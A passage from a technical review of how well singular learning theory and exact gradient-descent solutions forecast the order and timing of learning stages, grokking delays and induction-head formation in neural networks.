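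SGD training did match the Bayesian account in two ways. The loss curves plateaued at the losses of the same polygons that organize the posterior, which Chen and colleagues confirmed with 400 runs started from random posterior samples. At each transition, the loss fell while the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicts for a Bayesian learner that gets more data.

From this, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from one region to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some value of n. They compared free energies for the eight kinds of transition they had seen in training. Six appeared to have a Bayesian counterpart. The other two were inconclusive because the switch would come at such a small n that the constants could determine the result.

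The hypothesis would be useful for ruling transitions out, but not for predicting that one will happen, since it allows Bayesian switches that training never makes. It also doesn't predict when a transition will happen. In a batch of 30 SGD runs, Chen and colleagues chose starting weights to encourage transitions, but fewer than a third of the runs had any. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on AI safety, calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

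### Stages in reinforcement learning

The match between n and training steps is better when every step uses new data, as it often does in reinforcement learning. There, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Regret is the difference between the average reward of the best possible policy and that of the current one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, proved a version of the free energy formula with regret in place of loss and n as the number of recorded attempts at the task. A simple policy should give way to a better but more complex one at a size n* where

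n*/log n* = LLC gap / regret gap

The proof requires that no attempt can do better than the best expected result from its starting position. This holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the network can represent an optimal policy.

To test the idea, Elliott and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. A typical agent first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, taking the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimates in these stages were 28, 126 and 329, while regret fell at each transition. The theory had led Elliott and colleagues to expect this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but not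 the gradual fall in the LLC during the last stage, when the policy was no longer changing.

This success was in predicting the order of stages, and it is little evidence that the theory can predict their timing. Calculating n* would have been difficult, because the LLC estimates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 47 in the second stage and 85 in the third. n* also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task and the best policy unchanged, but it makes the regret gap ten times as large and reduces n* by more than a factor of ten. A forecast in training steps would need a way to fix that scale, which the theory doesn't provide.

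When Elliott and colleagues did predict timing, they fitted a formula to their own runs:

steps until the second policy ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

Here α is the share of games in which the cheese's position is random, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The formula's error was at most 9.1% on those runs. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it gives about 990 steps. It contains neither the LLC nor the regret, so its accuracy isn't evidence for the theory. It also doesn't predict whether the transition will happen. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, it gives about 1,740 steps, but at those settings the agents went straight from the first policy to the third.

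The skipped stage matters for safety as well as forecasting. An agent with the second policy seems competent whenever the cheese is in the corner, though it is not looking for cheese. A developer who stopped training at that policy would have the wrong agent, and more training would have fixed it.

### Grokking: which solution, and when

In grokking, the dataset is fixed and the network fits it almost perfectly both before and after generalizing. The n·L terms are then nearly equal, and the comparison depends on the LLC. If the generalizing solution has the lower LLC, it also has the lower free energy throughout training, so the formula can't explain why generalization is delayed.

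*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates how solutions that fit the data are ranked from when the network moves between them. The LLC determines the ranking, and the optimizer's dynamics determine the timing. The paper analyzes the ranking algebraically but studies the movement only through measurement.

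Their network has two layers and K hidden units, each of which squares its input, and it learns addition modulo p. For the memorizing solution, they assume that the hidden layer stays at its random starting values while the output layer fits the data. The LLC then lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For the generalizing solution, the LLC is K(3p − 1)/2 if every hidden unit contributes something distinct. This second formula implies that the final LLC should grow linearly with p and with K, and in the trained networks it did. Having a closed formula is an advance because it gives the LLC of a solution before any network has reached it.

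The two formulas do not establish, however, that the generalizing solution has the lower LLC. With the main experiment's values of p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give an LLC of at most 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. The comparison is unfair because the memorizing formula leaves out all the hidden-layer weights. Cullen and colleagues also note that the generalizing value would be lower if the trained network used fewer than K distinct units. The evidence that grokking moves towards a lower LLC comes from their measurements, in which the LLC, averaged over 100 seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed.

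### How long a switch takes

To predict timing, several researchers have borrowed Arrhenius's law from chemistry. Under this law, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the height of an energy barrier divided by the temperature. In a training run, the barrier would be a ridge in the loss between two solutions. The randomness of the updates would act as the temperature, so a higher learning rate or smaller batches would make the network move between solutions sooner.

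Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the hypothesis that the logarithm of the grokking delay varies linearly with the change in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction, but its R² was low, so the change in free energy accounted for little of the variation in the delay. In a second test, on 60 networks of the kind that forms polygons, even the direction of the slope depended on the method used to identify transitions in the loss curve, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

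A weak result is not surprising, because the rate in Arrhenius's law depends on the height of the barrier, not on how far the energy drops on the other side, and the same drop can occur with a low or a high barrier. Lakkapragada had no way to measure the barrier and lists measuring it as the next step. The drop in free energy also can't be used for forecasting here, because calculating it requires the LLC of a network that has already grokked.

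*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the barrier from how long a small network stays trapped in an overly simple solution, at learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The logarithm of the escape time fits a straight line against 1/temperature, with an R² of 0.991. The slope implies a barrier of about 0.15, but the lowest pass on the loss surface is only about 0.003 high. The paper attributes the difference to the geometry of a 170-dimensional space, where a low pass may be hard to find. A forecast that used the height of the lowest pass would have been wrong by a factor of 50 in the exponent. The usable value came from timing the escapes, so this too is a fitted forecast.

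The LLC does have a proper place in such a law. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved that the average time to move between two separate zero-loss regions is, apart from a logarithmic factor,

time ≈ C · T^(LLC − d/2) · exp(h/T)

Here T is the temperature, h is the height of the barrier and d is the number of weights. The LLC is that of the starting region, and C is a constant that depends on the shape of that region and of the saddle at the top of the barrier. In the regular case the LLC is d/2, so the middle factor equals 1 and the formula reduces to the classical law. A lower LLC means a longer stay. At T = 0.01, lowering it by 1 makes the stay about 100 times as long, all else being equal. But raising the barrier by just 0.046 has the same effect, so the LLC is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know the barrier height very precisely.

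The theorem assumes a low temperature, a single ordinary saddle on the best route, and noise that is equally strong in every direction. The noise in SGD varies with the position of the weights, which could change the form of the law. Wang and Zhu leave that case open. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, cites a theoretical result that escape times under SGD depend on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier, which makes them a power of the learning rate rather than an exponential. The experiment with the trapped network fits an exponential very well, so there are currently two candidate laws and no clear rule for choosing between them.

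### Choosing data to produce a structure

The theory has had more success predicting which way a network's structure will change if the training data change slightly. Researchers do this using susceptibilities, which measure how much some property of the network responds to a small shift in the data. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it magnetizes in a given field. The influence that Lee and colleagues tracked is one example, in which the property is the loss on another piece of text. Researchers estimate other susceptibilities with the same kind of random walk, which requires no retraining.

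Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this calculation in reverse. They collect the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each property and a column for each piece of data. A small change in the data, dh, should then change the structure by

dμ = χ · dh

Patterning starts with the desired dμ and solves for dh. If many data changes would give the same result, the method picks the smallest. There may also be no solution, if the available data don't affect the property being targeted.

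The first test used the same small language model as Hoogland and colleagues. Its susceptibilities linked the induction circuit to a recognizable set of tokens, mostly those repeating an earlier sequence. Wang and Murfet predicted that giving these tokens more weight in the loss would speed up the circuit's formation, and giving them less would slow or prevent it. They trained four new models at each of four weightings. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero weight. They formed earlier and were stronger at double or quadruple weight, and the quadruple-weight models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

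The direction of this result is not very surprising, because Howe prevented induction by removing repetition from the data, without calculating any susceptibilities. The method adds a way to find the relevant tokens.

The second test is more demanding because the right intervention isn't obvious. Networks learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. Two rules fit all the training data. One accepts strings whose parentheses nest properly, and the other accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but don't nest, so a network's answers on these strings show which rule it has learned. Since both rules fit the data equally well, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Raising the LLC of one solution should therefore make it rarer.

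Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that would do this. One kind was a properly nested string with two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding such strings to the data raised the LLC of the nesting solution and hardly affected the counting solution, as predicted. They then trained 100 new networks on the altered data, and all of them learned to count. Average accuracy on the left-out strings was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for 100 networks trained on the original data.

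Wang and Murfet designed another set of strings for the opposite purpose, to make nesting more common by raising the LLC of the counting solution. The strings instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. Nesting did become more common, as forecast, but not for the reason they had intended. Average accuracy on the left-out strings rose to 0.497. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for the equation, which is exact only for tiny changes.

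These experiments are probably the best evidence so far that LLC differences affect what SGD learns. Wang and Murfet also forecast the direction of the effect before they trained the new networks, but not the step at which a structure would form or the share of networks that would learn each rule. The susceptibilities came from networks that had finished training and already contained the induction circuit or one of the two rules. A developer could therefore use them to change the next run, but only after a run in which the structure had appeared.

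## Simple networks whose stages can be calculated before training

The free energy formula is expressed in numbers of data points, but a developer needs a forecast in training steps. For a few simple networks, researchers can solve the equations of gradient descent directly, without using a Bayesian learner. These solutions are the clearest examples of derived forecasts, but they hold only under conditions that few practical training runs meet.

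### Linear networks

A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, with no nonlinear step between layers, so a single layer could compute the same function as several. Training several layers is still complicated because the best change to one layer depends on the current weights of the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for how these weights change during training and found the same long plateaus and rapid improvements that appear in nonlinear networks.

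The calculation starts with a table of how strongly each input feature varies with each output feature in the training data. Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode links one input pattern to one output pattern and has a strength s. For example, if the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, the strongest mode might link the contrast between animals and plants to properties such as moving or having roots. A weaker mode might link the contrast between birds and mammals to feathers and fur.

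Suppose the network has two layers of weights. Let a be the size of the first layer's weights along one mode, and b the size of the second layer's. Their product, w = ab, measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when w = s. Gradient descent increases a at the rate b(s − w) and b at the rate a(s − w). While both are tiny, each holds the other back, which produces the plateau. If a and b start out equal, then

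dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

This is the equation for logistic growth, and its solution is an S-shaped curve:

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1) · e^(−2st))

Here w₀ is the starting value of w, and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. To find when the network has learned half of the mode, set w(t) to s/2. The denominator must then equal 2, so (s/w₀ − 1) · e^(−2st) = 1, which gives

t = log(s/w₀ − 1) / (2s)

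| Strength s | Half learned at t, for w₀ = 0.001 | Rise from 10% to 90%, for w₀ = 0.001 | Half learned at t, for w₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 6.91 |

At a learning rate of 0.0005, the times in the second column come to about 2,070, 3,800 and 6,910 steps. The network learns the strongest mode first and has nearly finished learning it before making much progress on the next. The modes determine what the network learns at each stage, so the order, timing and content of the stages all follow from the data and the starting weights.

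The formula also predicts which stages will never happen. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network ends up with only the strongest modes, one for each unit. Every other combination of modes is a saddle, which training eventually leaves. Training lingers near one saddle after another, and the network learns something new each time it escapes. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

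The plateaus depend on small starting weights. Making w₀ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles each wait, but the rise takes just as long as before, so the transition looks more abrupt. With w₀ = 0.1, a mode of strength 1 is already 10% learned at the start and improves without a plateau. The strengths also have to be well separated for the transitions to be distinct. Modes of strength 1.1, 1 and 0.9 reach the halfway point at times 3.18, 3.45 and 3.78, but each takes about 2 or more units of time to rise from 10% to 90%, so an observer would see one transition instead of three.

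The exact solution also assumes that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the learning rate is small, and that each mode starts out using its own direction in the hidden layer, so that modes don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this last assumption matters by training linear networks from small random weights, on 32 inputs with 1,000 output features arranged in a hierarchy. The formula was a reasonable approximation, although competition between the modes delayed learning somewhat. It also worked fairly well for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

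### Following neurons from dormant to active

Most interesting tasks require a nonlinear network. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure that approximates the training of many two-layer networks, linear or nonlinear, when all the starting weights are very small. The procedure treats each hidden neuron as either active or dormant, where a dormant neuron's weights are too small to affect the output much.

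Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF) goes like this:

1. Start with every neuron dormant. Calculate the residual, the difference between the right answers and the network's current outputs.
2. Calculate each dormant neuron's utility, which is the average product of its output and the residual after scaling its weights to length 1. A neuron with high utility produces something close to what the network is still missing.
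3. Let each dormant neuron's weights turn in whatever direction raises its utility fastest. They also grow, at a rate that depends on the utility, so keep a running total called the accumulated utility.
4. Find the first neuron whose accumulated utility reaches a threshold set by its starting size. That moment is the jump time, and the neuron becomes active.
5. Adjust all the active neurons together until the loss stops falling. This is cost minimization, and it produces the sharp drop in the loss.
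6. Calculate the new residual and return to step 2, until no dormant neurons remain or the loss has reached a minimum.

An active neuron can shrink back to dormancy during cost minimization, so a stage can remove structure as well as add it.

The procedure works because dormant neurons barely affect the residual, so each can develop independently of the others until one grows large enough to change the residual noticeably.

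The threshold depends on how many small weights multiply together to produce a neuron's effect on the output. With two, as in a linear network, the threshold is −log(r), where r is the starting length of the neuron's weights. With three, it is 1/r − 1. Reducing r from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the first threshold from 6.9 to 9.2 and the second from 999 to 9,999. A rough estimate of r is therefore enough to forecast the threshold in a linear network, but when three weights multiply together, a 10% error in r changes the forecast by about 10%.

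AGF becomes exact only as the starting weights approach zero. For a linear mode with s = 1 and w₀ = 0.001, AGF predicts a jump at t = 3.11 if the weights are already aligned with the mode, whereas the exact solution reaches the same size at 3.45. AGF's time is too early because it leaves out the slowdown in growth as w approaches s. With w₀ a thousand times smaller, the times are 6.56 and 6.91, so the relative error falls from 10% to 5%.

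Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF gives the right stages and times in this limit for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of weights and contributes through their product. They conjecture the same for ordinary two-layer linear networks, and their experiments support this. No one has yet proved the general case, so the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from comparing AGF's predictions with actual training.

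### Fourier features in modular addition

One of those comparisons uses modular addition. Kunin and colleagues represent each number by a fixed template of p values, arranged in a circle and shifted by that number of places. The network receives the shifted templates for two numbers and has to produce the template shifted by their sum. Its hidden neurons square their inputs, so each neuron's effect on the output depends on products of three small weights.

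Any such template is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier coefficients give the sizes of those waves. Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron's utility is greatest when its weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient. Once the active neurons have fitted that frequency, it disappears from the residual, and utility is then greatest at the frequency with the next largest coefficient. The network should therefore learn the frequencies one at a time, from largest coefficient to smallest.

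They tested this with p = 20 and a template made of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 hidden neurons learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its neurons split into groups, each tuned to one frequency. An AGF simulation that started from the same weights closely matched the growth of each frequency during training.

Some parts of this forecast can be calculated from formulas, without simulating training. Fitting a frequency with coefficient c lowers the loss by c²/p, so the plateaus in this example should be at losses of 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31, followed by zero. The timing formula gives only the earliest possible time for each jump, because it assumes that neurons align with the right frequency instantly. That assumption is safe for linear networks in the small-weight limit, but in networks like this one, neurons take a comparable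 amount of time to align and to grow, so the actual times have to come from the simulation. The earliest time is proportional to 1/c³, so halving a coefficient makes the minimum wait eight times as long from the same starting size.

We can learn little about grokking from this success, because Kunin and colleagues trained on all 400 pairs of numbers, so there were no unseen pairs and no delay before generalization. The rule also gives no order for the most common way of representing the numbers, in which the template is a single 1 followed by zeros, because all of the template's Fourier coefficients have the same size. A simulation that includes the starting weights might still give an order.

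*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis from modular addition to any finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be performed one after another, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. The network receives k operations and is trained to output their combined effect. Instead of waves, it learns components called irreducible representations, again one at a time.

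The theory ranks the components by a score that is higher for those with large coefficients and few dimensions. With the single-1 template, a two-dimensional component typically scores 0.71 times as much as a one-dimensional component when k = 2, but only 0.25 times as much when k = 5. The smaller gap at k = 2 explains why earlier researchers, who worked with pairs of operations, found it hard to tell whether networks learn simpler components first. The order was much clearer in experiments with longer sequences.

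Marchetti and colleagues also calculated how many hidden neurons are enough for a perfect solution. For addition modulo 20, 60 are enough with two numbers and 960 with five. They trained 2,205 networks on additions of this kind, and the widths at which learning became perfect were consistent with the formula. The formula can therefore be used to forecast whether the last stages can happen at all. Narrower networks often found partial solutions, though, and their training could be unstable, which the theory doesn't describe.

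### The first escape in deeper networks

AGF covers only networks with two layers. For deeper ones, Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts. In their networks, the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. The length of the plateau depends strongly on r:

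| Small layers (r) | Time until the first escape grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| 1 | a constant |
| 2 | log(1/ε) |
| 3 or more | 1/ε^(r−2) |

A chain of single weights shows where these rules come from. If r small weights multiply together, each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others, which is w^(r−1) when they all equal w. If they start at 0.01 and the constant of proportionality is 1, growing to 0.1 takes 2.3 units of time for r = 2, 90 for r = 3, and 4,950 for r = 4. The total number of layers has little effect on this scaling, because layers of ordinary size don't weaken the signal much.

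The data affect the plateau's duration only through a single number, Γ. It is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input vector by its target value and averaging the results over the dataset. Doubling Γ halves the plateau's duration. If two features of the target contribute to this average in opposite directions, they partly cancel and the plateau lasts longer, even if each feature is strong by itself.

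The theory leaves one constant undetermined for each r, so Rawal and DeWeese fitted it to training runs under a single condition, using images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They could then predict escape times quite accurately on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, for several artificial targets and starting scales. The predictions also held when they replaced idealized gradient descent with ordinary gradient descent or SGD. This is strictly a fitted forecast, but everything except the constant comes from theory.

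The calculation also forecasts only the first escape, not later transitions. Rawal and DeWeese study networks with a single output number and show that all the features of the target involved in the first escape grow together, in fixed proportions. This fits the linear theory, since a correlation table with only one output has only one mode. The calculation does not cover targets for which Γ is zero, such as exclusive-or, where the right answer is uncorrelated with either input alone.

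### Induction heads in a minimal transformer

The calculation closest to a known transition in language models is the one for induction heads. In Muşat and colleagues' minimal task, the transformer reads N pairs, each made up of an item and its label. It then sees one of the items again and has to give that item's label. Of the 19 directions in which the weights can move, only three grew large by the end of training, and they correspond to the three parts of an induction head:

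- α makes each label attend to the item before it, in the first layer.
- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item, in the second layer.
- γ copies that label to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three parameters to change, the induction head formed in nearly the same way, but slightly sooner. They then proved that the parameters always pass ½ in the order γ, β, α. The time γ takes to reach ½ is proportional to N, while the times for β and α are proportional to N², which explains why the time to form the complete head grows quadratically.

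The order follows from how much each part can improve the output before the others have developed. Untrained attention gives an average of everything in the context. The right label makes up about 1/N of that average, so copying the average to the output already helps a little, and γ grows at a rate proportional to 1/N. Attending to the right place in the second layer becomes useful only after γ has grown. The signal this requires from the first layer is also about 1/N of full strength, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ have grown, correct attention in the first layer improves the output greatly, and α rises quickly.

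This is a detailed forecast of a structure and the order in which its parts appear, but the order differs from what researchers have seen in other transformers. The parameter α is a form of attention to the previous token, and it develops last in the minimal model. Previous-token heads came first both in Howe's runs and in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. For ordinary text, part of the reason may be that attending to the previous token is useful by itself, whereas the minimal task scores only the final answer. Someone who relied on the minimal model would not expect the warning signal that Howe found.

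The proof also assumes that all weights start at exactly zero, that every update uses the average over all possible data, that the items, labels and positions are vectors at right angles to one another, and that the query always repeats the last item in the list. The formulas give growth rates without their constant factors, so a forecast in training steps requires following the three parameters numerically or fitting a constant to earlier runs.

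### A language with hierarchical structure

None of these tasks captures the many levels of structure in real text. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies an artificial language that has some of this structure. A sentence starts as one abstract symbol. A rule replaces the symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, other rules replace each of those, and after three rounds the result is a string of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols, and the rules are random. The transformer has to predict the last token from all the earlier ones.

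The same tokens can come from different rules, just as "I saw him with the binoculars" has two readings. The inside–outside algorithm makes the best possible prediction by combining the probabilities of all the possible structures without listing them one by one. Parley proposed calculating the best loss that a predictor could reach if it knew only some of the rules. The training loss should plateau at each of these values.

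The first two values come from short formulas, applied here to the test sentences, where every rule produces three symbols. A random guess among eight tokens has a loss of log 8, or 2.08. Suppose the network has learned which groups of three tokens the rules allow, and that the last three tokens form such a group. The two visible tokens then leave about two candidates for the third, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. But training also includes two-symbol rules, and at first the network can't determine whether one rule produced the last three tokens or only the last two. This uncertainty adds about 0.52 to the loss, so there should be an earlier plateau at 1.21. After the plateau at 0.69, the loss should fall twice more as the network learns rules at the second and third levels.

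Transformers with 6 and 12 layers, trained with the Adam optimizer, passed through these stages in this order, at losses close to the calculated ones. Parley also trained simple classifiers to read the hidden symbols of each sentence from the network's internal activity. The symbols needed for each stage became readable when the network reached that stage. The calculation had therefore correctly identified both what the network was learning and how much the loss would fall.

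Parley did not predict when the stages would occur. It took one checkpoint from each stage, at steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, which gives an idea of how far apart they are. More abstract symbols are expected to be learned later because the last token depends on them less directly, so the correlations are weaker and learning them takes more data. A theory of how much data each stage requires exists for a simpler language in which every sentence has the same structure, but Parley leaves the general case open.

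Whether a particular network will reach the last stage is also uncertain. No transformer with three layers, one for each level of rules, reached the final loss, even after about 10 million steps and with a range of settings. Parley conjectures that at least four layers are necessary. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the loss values alone, because they describe the best possible predictor, not the network being trained.

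### How far the calculations reach

All the timing results depend on the initial weights. Plateaus are longest and stages most clearly separated when these weights are much smaller than practitioners normally use. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that practical loss curves are not always visibly stepwise, and that AGF may apply only in particular regimes. They also suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of many small transitions, which the theory might still describe. The linear formula shows that this is possible, since modes of similar strength have overlapping transitions. But a forecast about thousands of overlapping transitions would be of little use for predicting when one particular ability will appear.

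The equations also describe an idealized optimizer, which takes infinitely small steps and usually uses all the data at each step. None of the timing formulas includes minibatch noise, Adam or weight decay. Leaving out weight decay matters a good deal for grokking, because the delay depends on it. The tests on images are encouraging, but they cover only the first escape.

Knowing the data is harder for some tasks than others. Anyone with a dataset can calculate the correlations that determine linear modes or Γ. For modular addition, the forecaster also has to know to break the task down into waves, which researchers first learned by examining trained networks. Parley wrote the grammar and so could calculate every plateau, but nobody knows the complete rules that generate ordinary text.

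Depth is probably the biggest theoretical obstacle. Marchetti and colleagues constructed recurrent and deep networks that combine operations much more efficiently than two-layer ones, but they did not prove that gradient descent finds these solutions. They describe developing a theory like AGF for such networks as a major open challenge.

### Formulas, simulations and their costs

How much computation a derived forecast saves depends on whether the derivation gives a formula or a smaller system that someone still has to run.

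| Calculation | What the formulas give | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues: linear networks | Order, content and time of every stage | Nothing more, if the assumptions hold |
| Kunin and colleagues: modular addition | Order, content and loss of every stage; earliest possible times | A simulation from the starting weights for the actual times |
| Rawal and DeWeese: first escape | How the time depends on ε, r and Γ | Calibration on training runs |
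| Muşat and colleagues: induction heads | Order of the three parts; how the times grow with N | A simulation of three parameters for the actual times |
| Parley: hierarchical language | Order of the stages; loss at the early plateaus | The inside–outside algorithm for later plateaus; a theory of timing |

Forecasting a linear network's stages takes one pass through the data to compute its statistics and one matrix decomposition, whereas training takes thousands of steps. This shortcut has little practical value because the same statistics also give the final solution directly, so nobody needs to train the network to find it.

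An AGF simulation may save much less computation. It has to follow every dormant neuron and then fit the active ones until the loss stops falling, which amounts to training a smaller network at each stage. But it uses the actual starting weights, so it can predict different times for different seeds.

The reduction for induction heads is greater. With 32 pairs in the context, a minimal transformer that meets the assumptions has at least 114,688 weights, which the simulation replaces with three numbers. But Muşat and colleagues could choose these three only after training the full model and seeing which parameters grew.

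Calibration can also take more training time than it saves. Rawal and DeWeese set their constants at the smallest starting scale, where the plateau is longest for any r above 1, and then predicted the shorter plateaus at larger scales. A developer would want to use quick runs to forecast a slow one instead. The scaling law allows this in principle, but it is most accurate when ε is small, so the quickest runs are the least reliable for calibration.

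## Laws fitted on some runs and applied to others

The constants in a fitted law may be wrong for runs that differ from those used to estimate them. Grokking and induction heads are good cases for checking how well such constants apply to other runs, because the laws for both are short formulas and researchers have published enough numbers to test them.

### The grokking delay

Once a network has memorized its training data, the gradients are small and weight decay causes most of the change in the weights. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηω, where η is the learning rate and ω is the weight decay. Let V be the squared weight norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the weights. V then shrinks by a fraction of about 2ηω per step, so it falls exponentially. Suppose the network generalizes when V reaches a threshold V*. The grokking delay is the time V takes to fall there from V_mem,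 its value at memorization:

delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2ηω)

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, adapted this formula to AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. The updates stay fairly large even when the gradients are tiny, and they partly undo the shrinkage. Truong and colleagues measured how fast V actually falls and added the result as a constant, κ:

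delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηω)

For a one-layer transformer, κ is about 0.24, so V falls about a quarter as fast as it would under weight decay alone. With η = 0.001, ω = 1 and V_mem five times as large as V*, the delay is 1.609/0.00048, or about 3,350 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Doubling the norm ratio to 10 adds only about 1,440 steps, because the delay depends on the ratio's logarithm.

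To test the law, they estimated κ and V* from ten runs at a single setting (modulus 97, η = 0.001, ω = 1). They took V* to be the value of V at which a typical network got half of the unseen pairs right. They then applied the law to 26 runs not used in the fitting, in which a one-layer transformer was trained with other learning rates and weight decays. The longest delay in these runs was 41 times the shortest, and the law's mean error was 17.7%. Changing only the seed at the setting used for fitting makes grokking times vary by about 20%, so it would be hard for any formula to do much better.

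The law also extrapolates from networks that grok early to networks that grok much later, which is the direction a developer would want. Networks at the calibration setting grok at about step 3,000, while those at the slowest held-out setting take about 45,550 steps. But the law can't forecast grokking before training starts, because V_mem has to come from the run itself. The forecaster must wait until the network gets 99% of the training pairs right. At the calibration setting this happens at about step 200, with more than 90% of the steps before grokking still to come.

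It is less clear that the norm contributes much to this success. Across 15 settings, the ratio of V* to V_mem was about 0.195, with a standard deviation of only 0.027. If the ratio were exactly constant, the delay would depend only on 1/(ηω). A cruder rule, which scales the 3,000 steps in proportion to 1/(ηω) and needs no measurement from the run, comes within about 23% of the typical grokking time on average at the nine held-out settings. A comparison by Truong and colleagues across their runs also casts doubt on the norm's contribution. The logarithm of V_mem over the final V accounted for only 8% of the variation in delay, and the slope was negative, whereas the law requires a positive one.

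All 26 test runs grokked, so the test could not measure how often the formula gives false alarms. The formula gives a finite delay for any network whose V_mem is above V*, including one that will never generalize.

### Other tasks and architectures

Truong and colleagues then added eight runs of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, which raised the mean error slightly, to 18.0%. This is weak evidence that the constants apply to a new architecture, because four of the ten calibration runs were also MLPs. Adding runs with other moduli brought the total to 46 runs and the mean error to 23.3%.

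Some errors were much larger than the average. The error was 9.5% for modulus 89, which is close to the calibration modulus of 97, but 45.9% for modulus 67 and 69.5% for modulus 53. With modulus 53, V_mem is about 7,300, so the formula gives a delay of about 2,100 steps, whereas the typical network grokked at step 8,100. Truong and colleagues attribute these errors to the threshold, which is lower for small moduli. That can only be part of the reason, because even with the threshold measured for modulus 53, about 1,200, the formula gives only about 3,600 steps.

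κ varies too. It was 0.21 for the MLP, and two kinds of two-layer transformer had values of 0.37 and 0.175. The two transformers differ in details such as layer normalization, an operation that rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size. Someone who knew only that a network was "a two-layer transformer" could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Nobody can yet calculate κ from AdamW's settings and the architecture, so each new architecture needs its own calibration runs.

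A forecast also depends on what counts as having grokked. In one of the two-layer transformers, all 29 seeds reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs between steps 2,040 and 4,240. Twenty of them reached 99% soon afterwards, but in the other nine the weights shrank too far and grew back, and accuracy did not reach 99% until between steps 5,700 and 46,880. With constants refitted on the twenty, the law predicted when the nine would reach 95% with a mean error of 15.5%, but it can't predict how much longer they take to reach 99%.

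### Blocking the fall in the norm

To test whether the shrinking weights matter, Truong and colleagues intervened at the moment of memorization, using three seeds for each intervention. The networks they left alone all grokked, at roughly 2,000 to 4,000 steps. When they either rescaled the weights after every step to keep V at V_mem or switched off weight decay, no network grokked within 30,000 steps. This is good evidence that the usual delay depends on weight decay, but the networks might still have grokked with longer training, since Power and colleagues' network generalized without weight decay after close to a million steps.

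A third intervention fits the law less well. Truong and colleagues shrank all the weights once by 10% and then let training continue. This cuts V by 19%, so according to the formula grokking should come about 420 steps sooner. Instead, the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. The evidence is weak with only three seeds, but the predicted speed-up lies just outside the interval.

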